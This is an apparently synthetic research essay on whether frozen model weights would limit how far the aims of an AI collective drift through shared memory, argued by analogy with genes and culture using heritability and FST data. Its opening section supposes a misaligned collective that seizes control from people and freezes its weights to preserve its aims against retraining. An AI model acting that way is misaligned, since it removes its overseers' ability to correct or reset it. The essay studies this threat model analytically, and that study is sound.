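# Does a Fixed Genome Bound Human Values, and Would Frozen Weights Bound an AI Collective's Aims?

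## The argument from human culture to frozen AI weights

The argument from human culture to frozen AI weights is an analogy about how far the aims of a group of AI systems could change after training stops. Moral codes differ widely between societies and between centuries, while human genes have changed much less. Something other than genes must therefore account for most of the variation, and the obvious candidate is culture, the information that people learn from one another. Similarly, an AI model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can have a growing store of notes and records that later runs read. If the weights act like a genome and the store acts like culture, the group's aims might change as human values have.

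An AI collective is many running copies of one model, or of a few models, that act together and share memory. The argument matters most if such a collective were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers never intended, and it seized control from people and then never retrained its model. A collective that wanted to keep its present aims would have a good reason to freeze its weights in this way, since training can change what a model pursues. The analogy with human culture casts doubt on whether frozen weights would be enough to keep those aims the same a century later.

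If the collective's aims stay fixed after a takeover, anyone who knew what the model valued on the first day would know, in broad terms, what the collective would go on to do with its power. If the aims drift (drift being a change in a group's values over time that nobody set as a goal), the starting values would not determine the outcome. The collective might become kinder to people or more hostile to them, and a bargain made with it in the first year might mean nothing to it by the fiftieth. A collective that began with good aims might also lose them. While developers are still in charge, they can respond to drift by resetting an AI to its initial state. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that they can almost always do this. After a takeover, the collective would decide whether to reset.

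### What genes fix and what they leave to learning

A genome is the complete set of DNA that an organism inherits. *Culture Is Essential*, an excerpt from Richerson and Boyd's book *Not By Genes Alone*, compares genes to a recipe for which the environment supplies the ingredients and sets the oven temperature, rather than to the blueprint people often picture, with one gene for each adult feature. Some traits hardly depend on the environment. For example, people grow five fingers on each hand almost everywhere. Other traits depend on it heavily, so people with similar genes can end up with very different body sizes depending on what they ate as children. Genes and environment also both shape the mind. Genes build a brain that can learn to speak, and the people around a child determine whether the child speaks English or Chinese.

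The human genome leaves out much of the knowledge people need to survive. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003) opens with the story of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, whose party set out in 1860 to cross Australia with camels and twelve weeks of food. When the supplies ran out, the men tried to trap birds and rats but could not work out how. They came to live on bread made from nardoo, a fern that the local Aboriginal people also ate. Nardoo is poisonous unless processed correctly, and the explorers did not know the method. Burke and Wills died, while their companion King survived because a group called the Yantruwanta took him in. The explorers had human brains and months of experience in the desert, but they lacked a body of knowledge that no single person could have invented in a lifetime. Henrich and McElreath think it certain that the same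 basic genetic endowment underlies Arctic foraging, tropical gardening and desert herding.

The story is about skills, however. Burke and the Yantruwanta both wanted to stay alive, and the Yantruwanta's culture gave them better means of doing so. The argument about AI concerns values, meaning what a person, group or AI system treats as worth pursuing for its own sake. Researchers on cultural evolution define culture broadly enough to cover both skills and values. Richerson and Boyd define it as information that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation and similar means, and that can affect what they do. They list values and attitudes alongside skills and beliefs.

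This view, known as dual inheritance theory or gene-culture coevolution, holds that each person inherits both genes and culture. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, liken the two to partners living in one body. People get their genes once, from two parents, but acquire culture throughout life from parents, siblings, peers and strangers. They can also choose whom to copy and improve a practice before passing it on, so culture tends to change faster than genes. After a cold-tolerant sweet potato reached the highlands of New Guinea a few centuries ago, populations there grew rapidly and several societies reorganised their economies and social life, in far less time than natural selection would need to substantially change a population's genes.

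Genes and culture influence each other. Evolved psychology makes some ideas more attractive or easier to learn than others, and culture changes which genes do well. For example, gene variants that help digest starch became more common after people took up farming. By contrast, nothing an AI collective writes in its records can alter its frozen weights. The closest human parallel is therefore a period too short for genes to change much in response to culture, which is why the argument appeals to recorded history rather than the species' long evolution.

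### What weights fix and what memory can change

NTIA's *Glossary*, published by the US government's telecommunications agency, defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well and behaves as its developers want. The weights are frozen if the developers leave them unchanged after training.

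A model with frozen weights can still act differently from one occasion to the next, because its output also depends on its context, which is all the text it receives when it acts, including instructions, the conversation so far and any notes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes how the model processes a prompt by computing a series of internal states from the fixed weights and the prompt together, which then determine its choice of the next word or word fragment. A different prompt produces different internal states and a different output, even though the weights stay the same.

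Context normally disappears when a task ends, but memory preserves some of it. Redwood Research distinguishes working memory, which an AI uses within one task, from long-term memory, which persists across many tasks and perhaps for as long as the model is used. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts existing forms of memory by where the information is stored: in separate units such as passages of text, in the model's parameters, or in its internal states. According to *Route to Remember* (2026), today's agents keep what they know about a user as text and reread it at every turn, which takes computation each time. In an experiment the paper reports, a model with such knowledge trained into its weights did well on recent material but forgot older facts, and it could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. A collective that stored its experience this way would be retraining itself,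 so the argument about frozen weights does not cover it. The argument covers only memory kept outside the weights, as text or other records that later runs read as context.

A model with frozen weights can still have a history if its copies share a memory. Each run takes the weights, the shared memory and a new task, produces an action, and adds an entry to the memory. The next copy therefore starts from a different place, even though its weights are the same. Freezing the weights doesn't settle whether this loop carries the group far from its origin, because that depends on the rule the weights embody. Doubling and halving are both fixed rules, for example, but repeated doubling makes any positive number grow without bound, while repeated halving brings every number toward zero.

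### The five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human genome has changed little over recorded history.
2. Human values have varied widely over that time.
3. So a fixed inherited endowment bounds values only loosely.
4. Frozen weights stand to accumulated memory as the genome stands to culture.
5. So frozen weights would bound an AI collective's aims only loosely.

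In a thought experiment, a hundred pairs of identical twins are separated at birth. One twin of each pair grows up in a village where decent people answer an insult with force, and the other in a village where decent people let it pass. The two groups have the same genes, but as adults they disagree about what is worth a fight, and they raise their children accordingly. Similarly, a thousand copies of one frozen model are divided into two groups. One group gets a notebook with entries in favor of keeping promises whatever the consequences, and the other gets a notebook with entries in favor of breaking a promise whenever that turns out better. Every copy reads its group's notebook before it acts and adds an entry afterwards. According to the analogy, the two groups could come to differ in their aims as the villages do, and the whole difference would lie in the notebooks.

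The two groups in this case begin with different notebooks, so the case illustrates how much room a fixed endowment leaves. Drift also requires something that moves a single group away from where it began. Richerson and colleagues name several such forces in human culture: random errors in teaching and learning, chance events in small populations, how well people who follow a practice fare, and learners' preferences about what to adopt. Similar forces could change a shared notebook. For example, a summary might drop a qualification, or the copies might keep consulting entries that proved useful and neglect the rest.

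### What evidence bears on each step

The steps need different kinds of evidence, and some are more open to doubt than others. Most of the dispute is over step 3, which infers loose bounds from human history, and step 4, which compares weights with a genome.

Geneticists can test the claim that the genome has changed little. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test so far. The team analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the neighbouring Near East. They looked for gene variants that had grown steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and found 479 places in the genome where this had happened in the past 10,000 years. That is far more change than earlier work had detected, but it was slow. The typical variant had an advantage or disadvantage of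 a little under 1% per generation. At that rate, a favoured variant that starts at a frequency of 13% reaches about 14% after ten generations. Akbari and colleagues also found that combinations of variants that today predict test scores, income and schooling shifted by between 0.6 and 1.1 standard deviations over the 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. They caution that nobody knows what these variants did for people in ancient societies, and none of the traits they single out is a moral value. It is therefore safest to claim only that over the last 2,000 years, at least in this region, genes have changed slowly compared with how fast a moral code can change.

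Evidence that values have varied widely comes from history, anthropology and surveys. The most useful cases involve groups with similar ancestry but different values. Richerson and Boyd give one from the United States, drawing on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. Settlers of both the North and the South came mostly from the British Isles and nearby parts of Europe, but white southerners believe more strongly that a man must defend his reputation. The rural and small-town South has higher rates of murder arising from arguments between acquaintances, but not of killings during robberies and other crimes. Nisbett and Cohen also ran an experiment in which a stranger bumped into some students and swore at them. A very large football player then walked toward each student down a narrow hall. Northerners gave way at about six feet whether or not they had been insulted. Southerners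 gave way at nine feet if they had not been insulted and at three feet if they had. The case supports step 2, but it also shows that culture can keep values stable, which complicates the argument from variation to drift. The southern code arose among herders who could not rely on the law to protect their animals, and it outlived those conditions because each generation learned it from the one before.

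The inference in step 3 goes beyond steps 1 and 2. Past variation shows that the genome permits at least the values people have actually held, but not what it rules out or whether societies with different moral codes share deeper ends. Evidence on these questions includes values found in nearly every society, studies of how people learn and pass on norms, and mathematical models of that process. Much also depends on whether "bounds" means that the genome makes some values impossible or that it makes some easier to keep. Specialists disagree even about whether genetic or cultural evolution has led the other. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued that inherited rules of mental development controlled cultural evolution until roughly the end of the last ice age. Richerson and colleagues think that culture often led and that human nature may be partly its product, although they allow that culture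 may not always, or ever, have led.

Step 4 is a claim about mechanisms, and historical evidence about people cannot settle it. The main difficulty is that a model's weights are produced by training on an enormous body of human writing, then by further training meant to shape conduct. The weights may therefore correspond to a genome and an upbringing together, in which case the fixed part of an AI collective would contain much that the fixed part of a human society does not. The relevant evidence is how strongly context can change a model's aims, as opposed to its choice of means. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) treats memory as a way a model's effective aims could change, while a commenter on the 2026 post *AI identity is not tied to its model* replies that context changes only a model's judgement of which actions serve the values it got from training.

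Researchers can test the conclusion in step 5 directly by running frozen models for long periods and observing what happens. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies goal drift, defined as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. It examines whether an agent keeps to a task that someone assigned to it, which is a narrower question than what a whole group values. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, by Jones and Hauert (2026), comes closer to the setting of the argument. Its agents worked in groups of three and kept no context of their own from one turn to the next, but they could send messages and edit a shared text store that steadily decayed. The agents cooperated, found ways to manage the store, and produced elaborate writings that kept evolving, though nobody had designed them to. Messages and a shared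 store can thus support something like a culture among agents that remember nothing themselves. However, changes in the agents' writings don't establish that their aims changed, so a test of step 5 would have to measure aims as well.

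## What it means for genes to limit culture

Whether the human genome bounds values loosely or tightly depends on what a bound is, and scholars arguing about it since the 1970s have meant different things by it. The best-known image comes from E. O. Wilson, who wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that genes hold culture on a leash. In *Comparative Social Theory*, Wilson (1979) added that the leash is short for some behaviours, such as eating and basic facial expressions, and long for others, such as dress, religious ritual and art.

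The mechanism behind the image is natural selection. Suppose a culture takes up a practice that leads many people to die young or have no children. People with an inherited tendency to resist the practice will leave more descendants, so the tendency will become more common. Wilson thought such resistance was inevitable, because nearly every kind of behaviour that researchers had examined varied partly with people's genes. However, this mechanism doesn't prevent a society from adopting the practice, because selection acts only afterwards, over many generations.

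### Epigenetic rules and their critics

In *Genes, Mind and Culture* (1981), Wilson and his Harvard colleague Charles Lumsden proposed that genes influence culture through "epigenetic rules", inherited regularities in how a mind develops. These rules affect what people notice, remember and feel, and so make some cultural choices more likely than others. Wilson gave two examples in a BBC radio debate about the book, transcribed as "Genes, Mind and Culture" (Maddox, Wilson and colleagues, 1984). People who grow up in the same household during their first six years rarely develop full sexual interest in each other, which makes sibling incest uncommon. People also see the continuous spectrum as four basic colours. In an experiment in New Guinea, people with few colour words of their own took twice as long to learn invented words centred on the boundaries between the basic colours as words centred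 in the middle of them.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton objected in the debate that no observation could refute the theory, because the book allows for rules so weak that people show no preference, and treats even that indifference as genetically encoded. By the same reasoning, Quinton said, the police determine the writing of nature poetry, since they do nothing about it. The geneticist John Turner agreed that human culture depends on human genes, since chimpanzees don't share it, but he thought this almost a tautology. John Bowker, a scholar of religion, complained that the book describes the rules as forcing profound changes and strongly altering social patterns, metaphors that leave it unclear what the rules do. He preferred the word "constraint", and pointed out that genes would then be one constraint among many.

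The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that genes hold culture on only a loose leash when he reviewed Lumsden and Wilson's next book for The New York Review of Books in 1983. The book listed seven inherited biases, including infants' liking for sugar and for face-like patterns, young children's fear of strangers, and phobias about ancient dangers such as snakes. Gould accepted all seven but denied that they dictate much about any particular culture. He thought history explained the differences between cultures far better than genes did. He pointed to Lumsden and Wilson's own admission that India's castes, after two thousand years of separation, apparently differ only slightly in blood type and other measurable traits. Lumsden and Wilson, replying to a critic of *Genes, Mind and Culture*, maintained that their theory could already explain much of the difference between cultures.

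The seven biases are poor evidence for or against genetic limits on values. Most concern perception or infants' reactions, which researchers can measure easily, and only incest avoidance comes close to a moral value. Wilson conceded in the radio debate that the models probably applied at best to a few simple cases with strong biases. He also acknowledged that a religious impulse or a group decision can override a very strong individual inclination.

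### Copied, evoked and reconstructed culture

Dual inheritance theory gives culture more independence than the leash metaphor does. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson argue that copying others involves a trade-off. A young Arctic hunter could not invent a kayak alone, so he does better to copy the boats around him and change very little. But people who accept most of what they see others do will also pick up harmful beliefs, and natural selection could not remove this weakness without losing the benefits of copying. People also learn from many others besides their parents, so an idea can spread even if those who hold it have fewer children. Boyd and Richerson still think inherited preferences matter, because without dislikes such as the aversion to bitter tastes, culture would no longer tend to help people survive.

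In this theory, culture can also affect which genes spread. In *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, Irons (2009) summarises the argument that competition between groups with different customs favoured genes for cooperating within one's own group and competing hard with outsiders. Irons adds that those who proposed the theory have done little to test it directly. In *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, Stanford (2019) describes Boyd's related claim that genes gave people a strong disposition to follow and enforce norms but did not fix their content. A harmful norm can then last a long time because people punish those who break it.

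The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think much of what anthropologists call culture does not pass from person to person. They imagine jukeboxes with the same records and the same program, which picks a record according to local conditions. Every jukebox in Brazil plays one tune and every jukebox in England plays another, though no machine has copied its neighbour. They call the human equivalent "evoked" culture, meaning differences between groups that arise because the same inherited psychology responds differently to different surroundings. They accept that people also learn some beliefs and values from one another.

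The anthropologist Dan Sperber offers a third account, in which people do learn from each other but rarely make exact copies. Learners rebuild an idea from what they see and hear, and human minds tend to rebuild it in similar ways. After many retellings the idea may settle near an attractor, a state toward which repeated transmission tends from many starting points. Boyd and Richerson describe a case from the work of Pascal Boyer, who studied beliefs about ghosts among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. Once Fang children learn that ghosts are beings with minds, they infer on their own that ghosts can see and want things.

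In *Recent Critiques of Dual Inheritance Theory*, Richerson rejects a strong version of this view, which doubts that imitation and adaptation matter much in cultural evolution. The two sides are closer on how learning works. Boyd and Richerson agree that ideas do not simply transfer from one mind to another, but they think complex practices such as kayak building still develop through many small changes to what people copy.

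### Four claims about constraint

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, summarises the critics' argument that any biological constraints on culture are too weak to be significant, and that models of genetic evolution will therefore be of little use in understanding how human behaviour varies. The premise is ambiguous. The statement that genes constrain values could mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

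| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer limit: people cannot come to hold certain values | Determined attempts to instil the value fail everywhere | One group that sincerely holds it |
| Bias: some values are easier to learn or keep | Learners with equal exposure to two values take up the same one more readily in many cultures | Equal uptake, or a preference that reverses from culture to culture |
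| Pull back: values return after a disturbance | A society that has moved away from a value drifts back once the pressure ends | The new value lasts for many generations with no pressure behind it |
| Fixed rule: conditions determine values | Unrelated groups in the same conditions hold the same values | Groups in the same conditions keep different values because their ancestors did |

One counterexample would refute an outer limit, but establishing one is hard. If no known society has held some value, the reason may only be that nobody has tried to teach it. Anyone who proposes a limit also has to name the excluded values in advance, or the claim becomes as empty as Quinton feared. The New Guinea experiment is a good model for testing a bias, since it compared how easily the same kind of learner took up two alternatives. A single society with an unusual value would not refute a bias, because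 a bias makes the value rarer without excluding it. Formal models can address how far a small bias adds up over many generations.

The claim that genes pull culture back is hard to test because a society could return to an old value for several reasons, which work at different speeds. Selection on genes would take centuries or longer. Wilson also argued for a faster cause, that long departures from the brain's inborn motivations end in dissatisfaction and social instability. Sperber's attraction could work within a few retellings. A society might also return to an old value because its neighbours never gave it up, which would not be evidence of a genetic pull.

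A thought experiment by Boyd and Richerson could serve as a test of the fixed rule. They imagine moving a group of baboons from the wetlands of the Okavango Delta to the desert of western Namibia. They expect that the newcomers would soon behave much like the local baboons, even without meeting any, because baboons inherit most of what they need to know. People often fail this test. For example, the code of honour in the American South outlived the herding life in which it arose, so present conditions alone cannot explain it. Stanford reports that Boyd finds many cultural traits follow a group's history even where local needs seem to favour something else.

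The argument from human history infers from the variety of human values that genes bound them only loosely. This inference would fail if the genome set one fixed rule mapping a society's conditions to its values. Societies could then differ as much as they do while the genome still determined what each valued in its own circumstances. Variation is therefore evidence of loose bounds only to the extent that differences in conditions don't explain it.

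### Celibate orders and falling birth rates

Wilson wrote that natural selection would work against celibacy. Monks and nuns show that people can adopt a value directly opposed to reproduction, so genes don't rule out such a value. A society in which everyone was celibate would die out, but only because no children would be born, and that would be true whatever people's genes inclined them to value. Celibate orders last by recruiting other people's children. Christian and Buddhist monasteries have done so for well over a thousand years. Boyd and Richerson give the Shakers, a celibate American sect, as an example of a group that failed to recruit. Most people never join such an order, which could reflect a genetic bias against celibacy, but could also reflect strict entry rules or parents who want grandchildren.

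Selection might eventually make celibacy less appealing, but only slowly. Suppose that carriers of some gene variant have a 2% chance of joining a celibate order, other people have a 1% chance, and everyone who stays outside has the same number of children on average. Carriers then have about 1% fewer children than other people. In the simplest model of inheritance, a variant that half the population carries would take about 108 generations, or some 3,000 years, to fall to a quarter. The orders could go on recruiting throughout. To explain celibacy, a defender of the fixed rule would instead have to name conditions under which orders grow, such as a shortage of land for younger sons, and show that they grow under those conditions whatever the local religion.

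The fall in birth rates since the 19th century is a harder case because whole populations changed. In several European countries, women had four or five children on average in the mid-19th century but only about two by the 1930s. Genes cannot have changed much in so few generations, so the same genome must permit both large and small families. If people inherit a bias toward wanting many children, other influences outweighed it.

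Researchers disagree about what those influences were. Richerson and Boyd treat low fertility as maladaptive, meaning that it reduces reproductive success, and their theory implies that imitation will spread some maladaptive practices. Irons agrees that it is maladaptive but sees merit in another explanation, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. On this account, people inherited motives that led to many children in past environments but lead to few in modern conditions. For example, a wish for status might once have encouraged people to have large families and might now encourage them to spend longer in education and marry late.

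If mismatch is the right explanation, a fixed rule could have been operating the whole time. Genes would then tightly control people's choices even though those choices reduced the number of genes passed on. The decline in births refutes the idea that evolved motives always serve reproduction, but it does not show that the motives are weak. A better test would compare communities with similar incomes, child mortality and schooling but different languages or religions. If births fell at the same time in all of them, that would favour the fixed rule, whereas a fall that spread from one community to the next through personal contact would favour imitation.

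The decline in birth rates is too recent to test the slow genetic pull Wilson described. In the radio debate, Turner argued that modern culture changes too quickly for genes to follow. If people had two thousand years to choose whether to wear seat belts, he said, the choice might alter their genes, but societies go from introducing belts to wearing them universally within decades. Wilson called this an accurate summary of his own models. He replied that human choice slows genetic evolution only by a factor of three or four, and that a population has probably begun to adapt genetically to a choice that stays open for 200 years. Low birth rates are younger than that in most countries. Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, propose that cultural adaptation is taking over from genetic adaptation in the long term, which would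 gradually weaken Wilson's leash.

### Why heritability does not measure constraint

Geneticists have looked for DNA variants associated with moral attitudes and political orientation. Many readers would take a high heritability for such a trait as a sign that genes tightly constrain it. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. If genetic and environmental influences are independent and additive, heritability equals the genetic variance divided by the total variance.

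A hypothetical survey scores people from 0 to 100 on how much weight they give to obeying their elders. In one society, everyone attends the same schools and hears the same sermons. The genetic variance is 80 and the environmental variance is 20, so heritability is 80/100, or 0.8. A second society has the same genes but contains many sects with different teachings, which raise the environmental variance to 320. Its heritability is 80/400, or 0.2, although the genes have the same effect in both societies.

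Now suppose that a religious revival in the first society raises everyone's score by 40 points, taking the average from 30 to 70. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is 10 points, so nearly everyone now scores higher than nearly anyone did before. But everyone moved by the same amount, so the variances are unchanged and heritability is still 0.8. A highly heritable value can therefore shift greatly without any change in genes. A trait can also have low heritability even though it depends heavily on genes. Genes give almost everyone five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number can be low because people hardly differ genetically in this respect and accidents cause many of the differences that do exist.

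Measured heritability changes with culture in this way. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2022) discusses a study of reading and spelling scores in twins. In kindergarten, heritability was 0.84 in Australia but only 0.33 in Sweden and Norway. A year later, the Scandinavian figure had risen to 0.79. Australian schools teach reading in kindergarten, but Scandinavian schools start in first grade, so until then a Scandinavian child's reading depends heavily on how much the family teaches at home. Common schooling removes much of that difference, so genes account for more of the remaining variation in scores.

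Culture can also change how much genes matter. Uchiyama and colleagues report that the heritability of family size rose substantially in the United States in the mid-20th century, probably because new social values made a wider range of reproductive choices acceptable. So genetic differences explained more of the variation as people gained more freedom to choose. The finding bears on the pull-back claim, because selection can act only on inherited differences that affect how many children people have. But it doesn't show which family sizes, or which values, people are unable to adopt.

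Wilson's definition in *On Human Nature* is also restricted to differences between people. Wilson calls a trait genetically determined if it differs from other traits at least partly because of distinctive genes, as blue eyes differ from brown ones. Everyone would share a limit on human values, so studies that compare people could miss it completely.

### Which differences in values count

Whether the bounds on values are "loose" depends on which differences in values count. Wilson argued that sociologists see enormous variety in human societies because they study them in detail, while a zoologist who compares tens of thousands of social species sees them as a small cluster. To show how similar all human moralities look by comparison, he invented a termite civilisation whose ethics prize darkness, a caste system and eating the sick, and condemn workers who reproduce.

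Gould could accept all of this and still call the leash loose. He thought a one-foot leash differed in kind from a long one, because the short leash fixes a particular institution and the long one allows a broad range of them. Suppose one town tolerates heretics and another burns them, though both honour parents, reward loyalty and fear God. An observer from a very different species might see no important difference between the towns, but a heretic would survive in only one of them. Survey researchers can measure the distance between two societies, but the result depends on which questions they ask and how they weight the answers.

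The right scale therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. The argument about an AI collective is about how it would treat people, so a change in its aims could matter a great deal even if it were tiny relative to everything a mind might pursue. For example, a collective that keeps its agreements with people might agree about almost everything else with one that breaks them whenever it would benefit.

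## How far values differ between and within societies that share a genome

Researchers often compare the values of two societies using FST, a statistic from population genetics that gives the share of total variation found between groups rather than within them. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of answers, and 1 when the members of each group all agree but the groups disagree. The same formula works for gene variants and survey answers, so researchers can check whether societies with very similar genes also have very similar values. Societies "share a genome" only in the loose sense that their members carry mostly the same gene variants at similar frequencies.

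### How FST works

Consider a question with two possible answers, yes and no. Let p be the share of a group that answers yes, and p̄ the average of p across groups of equal size. Then:

FST = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The top of the fraction is the variance of the group shares around their average, and the bottom is the total variance among individuals.

Suppose that 70% of people in one town and 30% in another think adults should obey their elders. The average is 0.5 and each town is 0.2 away from it, so the variance is 0.04. Dividing the variance by 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) gives an FST of 0.16. Two people picked at random from both towns together disagree 50% of the time, while two from the same town disagree 42% of the time. This is a 16% reduction, which is another way to read the FST.

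If 54% of one town and 46% of the other favored punishing disobedience, the FST would be only 0.0064. Yet the two towns would pass opposite laws if each decided the question by majority vote.

### Neighbours with similar genes and different norms

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic FST between neighbouring countries. For the cultural figure, they used the World Values Survey, a poll conducted in dozens of countries, and treated each question like a position in the genome and each answer like a gene variant. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) gives their average cultural FST as 0.08, roughly ten times the genetic figure. *Genetic Structure of Europeans* reports even smaller genetic differences between neighbouring populations, with an FST of 0.001 or less. Its largest value was 0.023, between southern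 Italians and an isolated community in Finland.

People in different countries often live under different governments and schools, so comparisons between smaller societies are also useful. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, asked 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya (the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana) about 49 norms concerning matters such as cattle raids, punishment and family life. Cultural FST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people and between Turkana grazing territories. Handley and Mathew did not collect DNA, but they cite a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest genetic FST was 0.002.

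The differences in norms were correlated with differences in how people thought they should treat outsiders. Handley and Mathew described 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and varied the stranger's group. In their statistical model, raising the cultural FST between two groups from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a person would endorse cooperating. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the model included cultural distance. However, the two distances were strongly correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate, and it is unclear whether norms change sharply at ethnic boundaries or gradually with distance. Interests also mattered, since the Rendille, a small and militarily weak people, were more willing to cooperate with the powerful Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they shared more norms with the other clan.

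Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, describe Hong Kong as culturally similar to both China and Britain, though it is genetically much closer to China. They give its genetic FST as 0.001 from China and 0.040 from Britain, and attribute its cultural similarity to Britain to the century or so of British involvement there.

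### Variation between and within countries

Muthukrishna and colleagues also calculated cultural distances from the United States and from China, using answers that 170,247 people in 80 countries gave between 2005 and 2014. Many of the distances lie between 0.10 and 0.20, and the full range is from 0.026 (the United States and Canada) to 0.262 (China and Qatar). The team merged answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" so that a habit of giving emphatic answers would not count as a difference in values. This could hide differences in how strongly people hold a view.

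The team's figures are easier to compare with each other than with those of other studies. Their printed formula for categorical answers divides by one less than the number of groups. This would double the result for the two towns from 0.16 to 0.32. It would also give completely opposed groups a score of 2, although the team says the maximum is 1.

Values vary within countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average FST of 0.11 between regions of India, close to the 0.115 between the United States and Japan. The average was 0.05 between regions of China and 0.01 between regions of the United States.

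Using survey data from 76 countries, Desmet and colleagues found that 7.4% of the world's variation in values lay between countries and 92.6% lay between people within the same country. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for about 1.2% of the variation within a typical country, although a person's ethnicity helped to predict the answers to 43% of the questions. On average, two people from the same country gave different answers to a randomly chosen question 53% of the time. The figure ranged from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia.

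| Groups compared | What the researchers compared | FST | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring European populations | Genes | 0.001 or less | *Genetic Structure of Europeans* |
| Clans and grazing territories, northern Kenya | Norms | 0.002–0.058 | Handley and Mathew |
| Ethnic groups within a country (average) | Survey answers | 0.012 | Desmet and colleagues |
| 76 countries | Survey answers | 0.074 | Desmet and colleagues |
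| Four herding peoples, northern Kenya | Norms | 0.087–0.215 | Handley and Mathew |
| United States and Egypt | Survey answers | 0.234 | Muthukrishna and colleagues |

Culture may account for much more than 7.4% of the variation in values, because people in the same country also learn from different families, churches and newspapers. Some of the variation within countries reflects genes or personal experience, and some is error. If one person in ten in each of the two towns accidentally gave the wrong answer, the recorded shares would be 66% and 34% instead of 70% and 30%, and FST would fall from 0.16 to 0.10.

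Small differences in values between ethnic groups can also have serious effects. Desmet and colleagues found that civil war was more likely in countries where these differences were larger, even though they were a small part of the total variation in values.

### What cultural FST implies about competition between groups

Bell, Richerson and McElreath used FST to test whether competition between groups could spread customs that are costly to individuals. In a simple model that goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, each cooperative person pays a cost c to produce a benefit b that the whole group shares. Cooperation spreads if FST is greater than c/b, so the benefit must be more than 12.5 times the cost when FST is 0.08, and more than 500 times when it is 0.002. In this model, competition between groups has much more scope to shape culture than genes.

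Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, argue that this reasoning holds only for some kinds of interaction. The simple model assumes that a person gives up the same amount by cooperating however many others cooperate, but the best choice often depends on what others are doing. Whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, need a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail out the boat, so a crew of only harpooners would fail. If FST is high for such roles, people with the same speciality are concentrated in the same groups, and each group lacks the other specialists it needs. When everyone benefits from following the same convention, such as driving on one side of the road, a high FST can keep some groups on the minority convention for longer. In Beheim and Bell's model, greater cultural distance can either slow or speed the spread of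 traits that benefit groups, so a high cultural FST doesn't reveal which values will prevail.

### Changes in values since 1981

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries moved apart on 27 of 40 questions in the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each of seven rounds. The average increase in standard deviation was small, at 0.004 per round, but the increase was much larger on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

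Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. With the two countries weighted equally, FST on this question rose from about 0.005 to 0.11. Acceptance of divorce rose in both countries but at different speeds, from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

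Part of the 141% rise may come from changes in which countries were included. In one of their analyses, Jackson and Medvedev had data for 11 countries in the first round and a more varied set of 52 in the last. The overall divergence does not depend on this. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the two later decades than in the first. But they were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and the divergence on the fastest-changing questions had also levelled off by the later rounds. Meanwhile, countries in the same region became more alike. The data are evidence that values can change quickly, but not that they keep diverging indefinitely.

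These changes happened too fast for natural selection to explain. Suppose, unrealistically, that each child inherited a parent's view of obedience through a single gene. For the share of Australians who value obedience to fall from 39% to 18% in two generations, people who valued it would have had to leave about 40% fewer children than others in each generation. In the ancient-DNA study of Europe and the Near East, the typical difference was under 1%. Migration can change a population faster than selection can, and Jackson and Medvedev mention it as a possible contributor, along with political change.

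A fixed rule linking conditions to values could still explain the speed of change, because conditions changed quickly too. Jackson and Medvedev offer a partial test. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Income alone does not determine this value. A defender of the fixed rule could point to other conditions, such as Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

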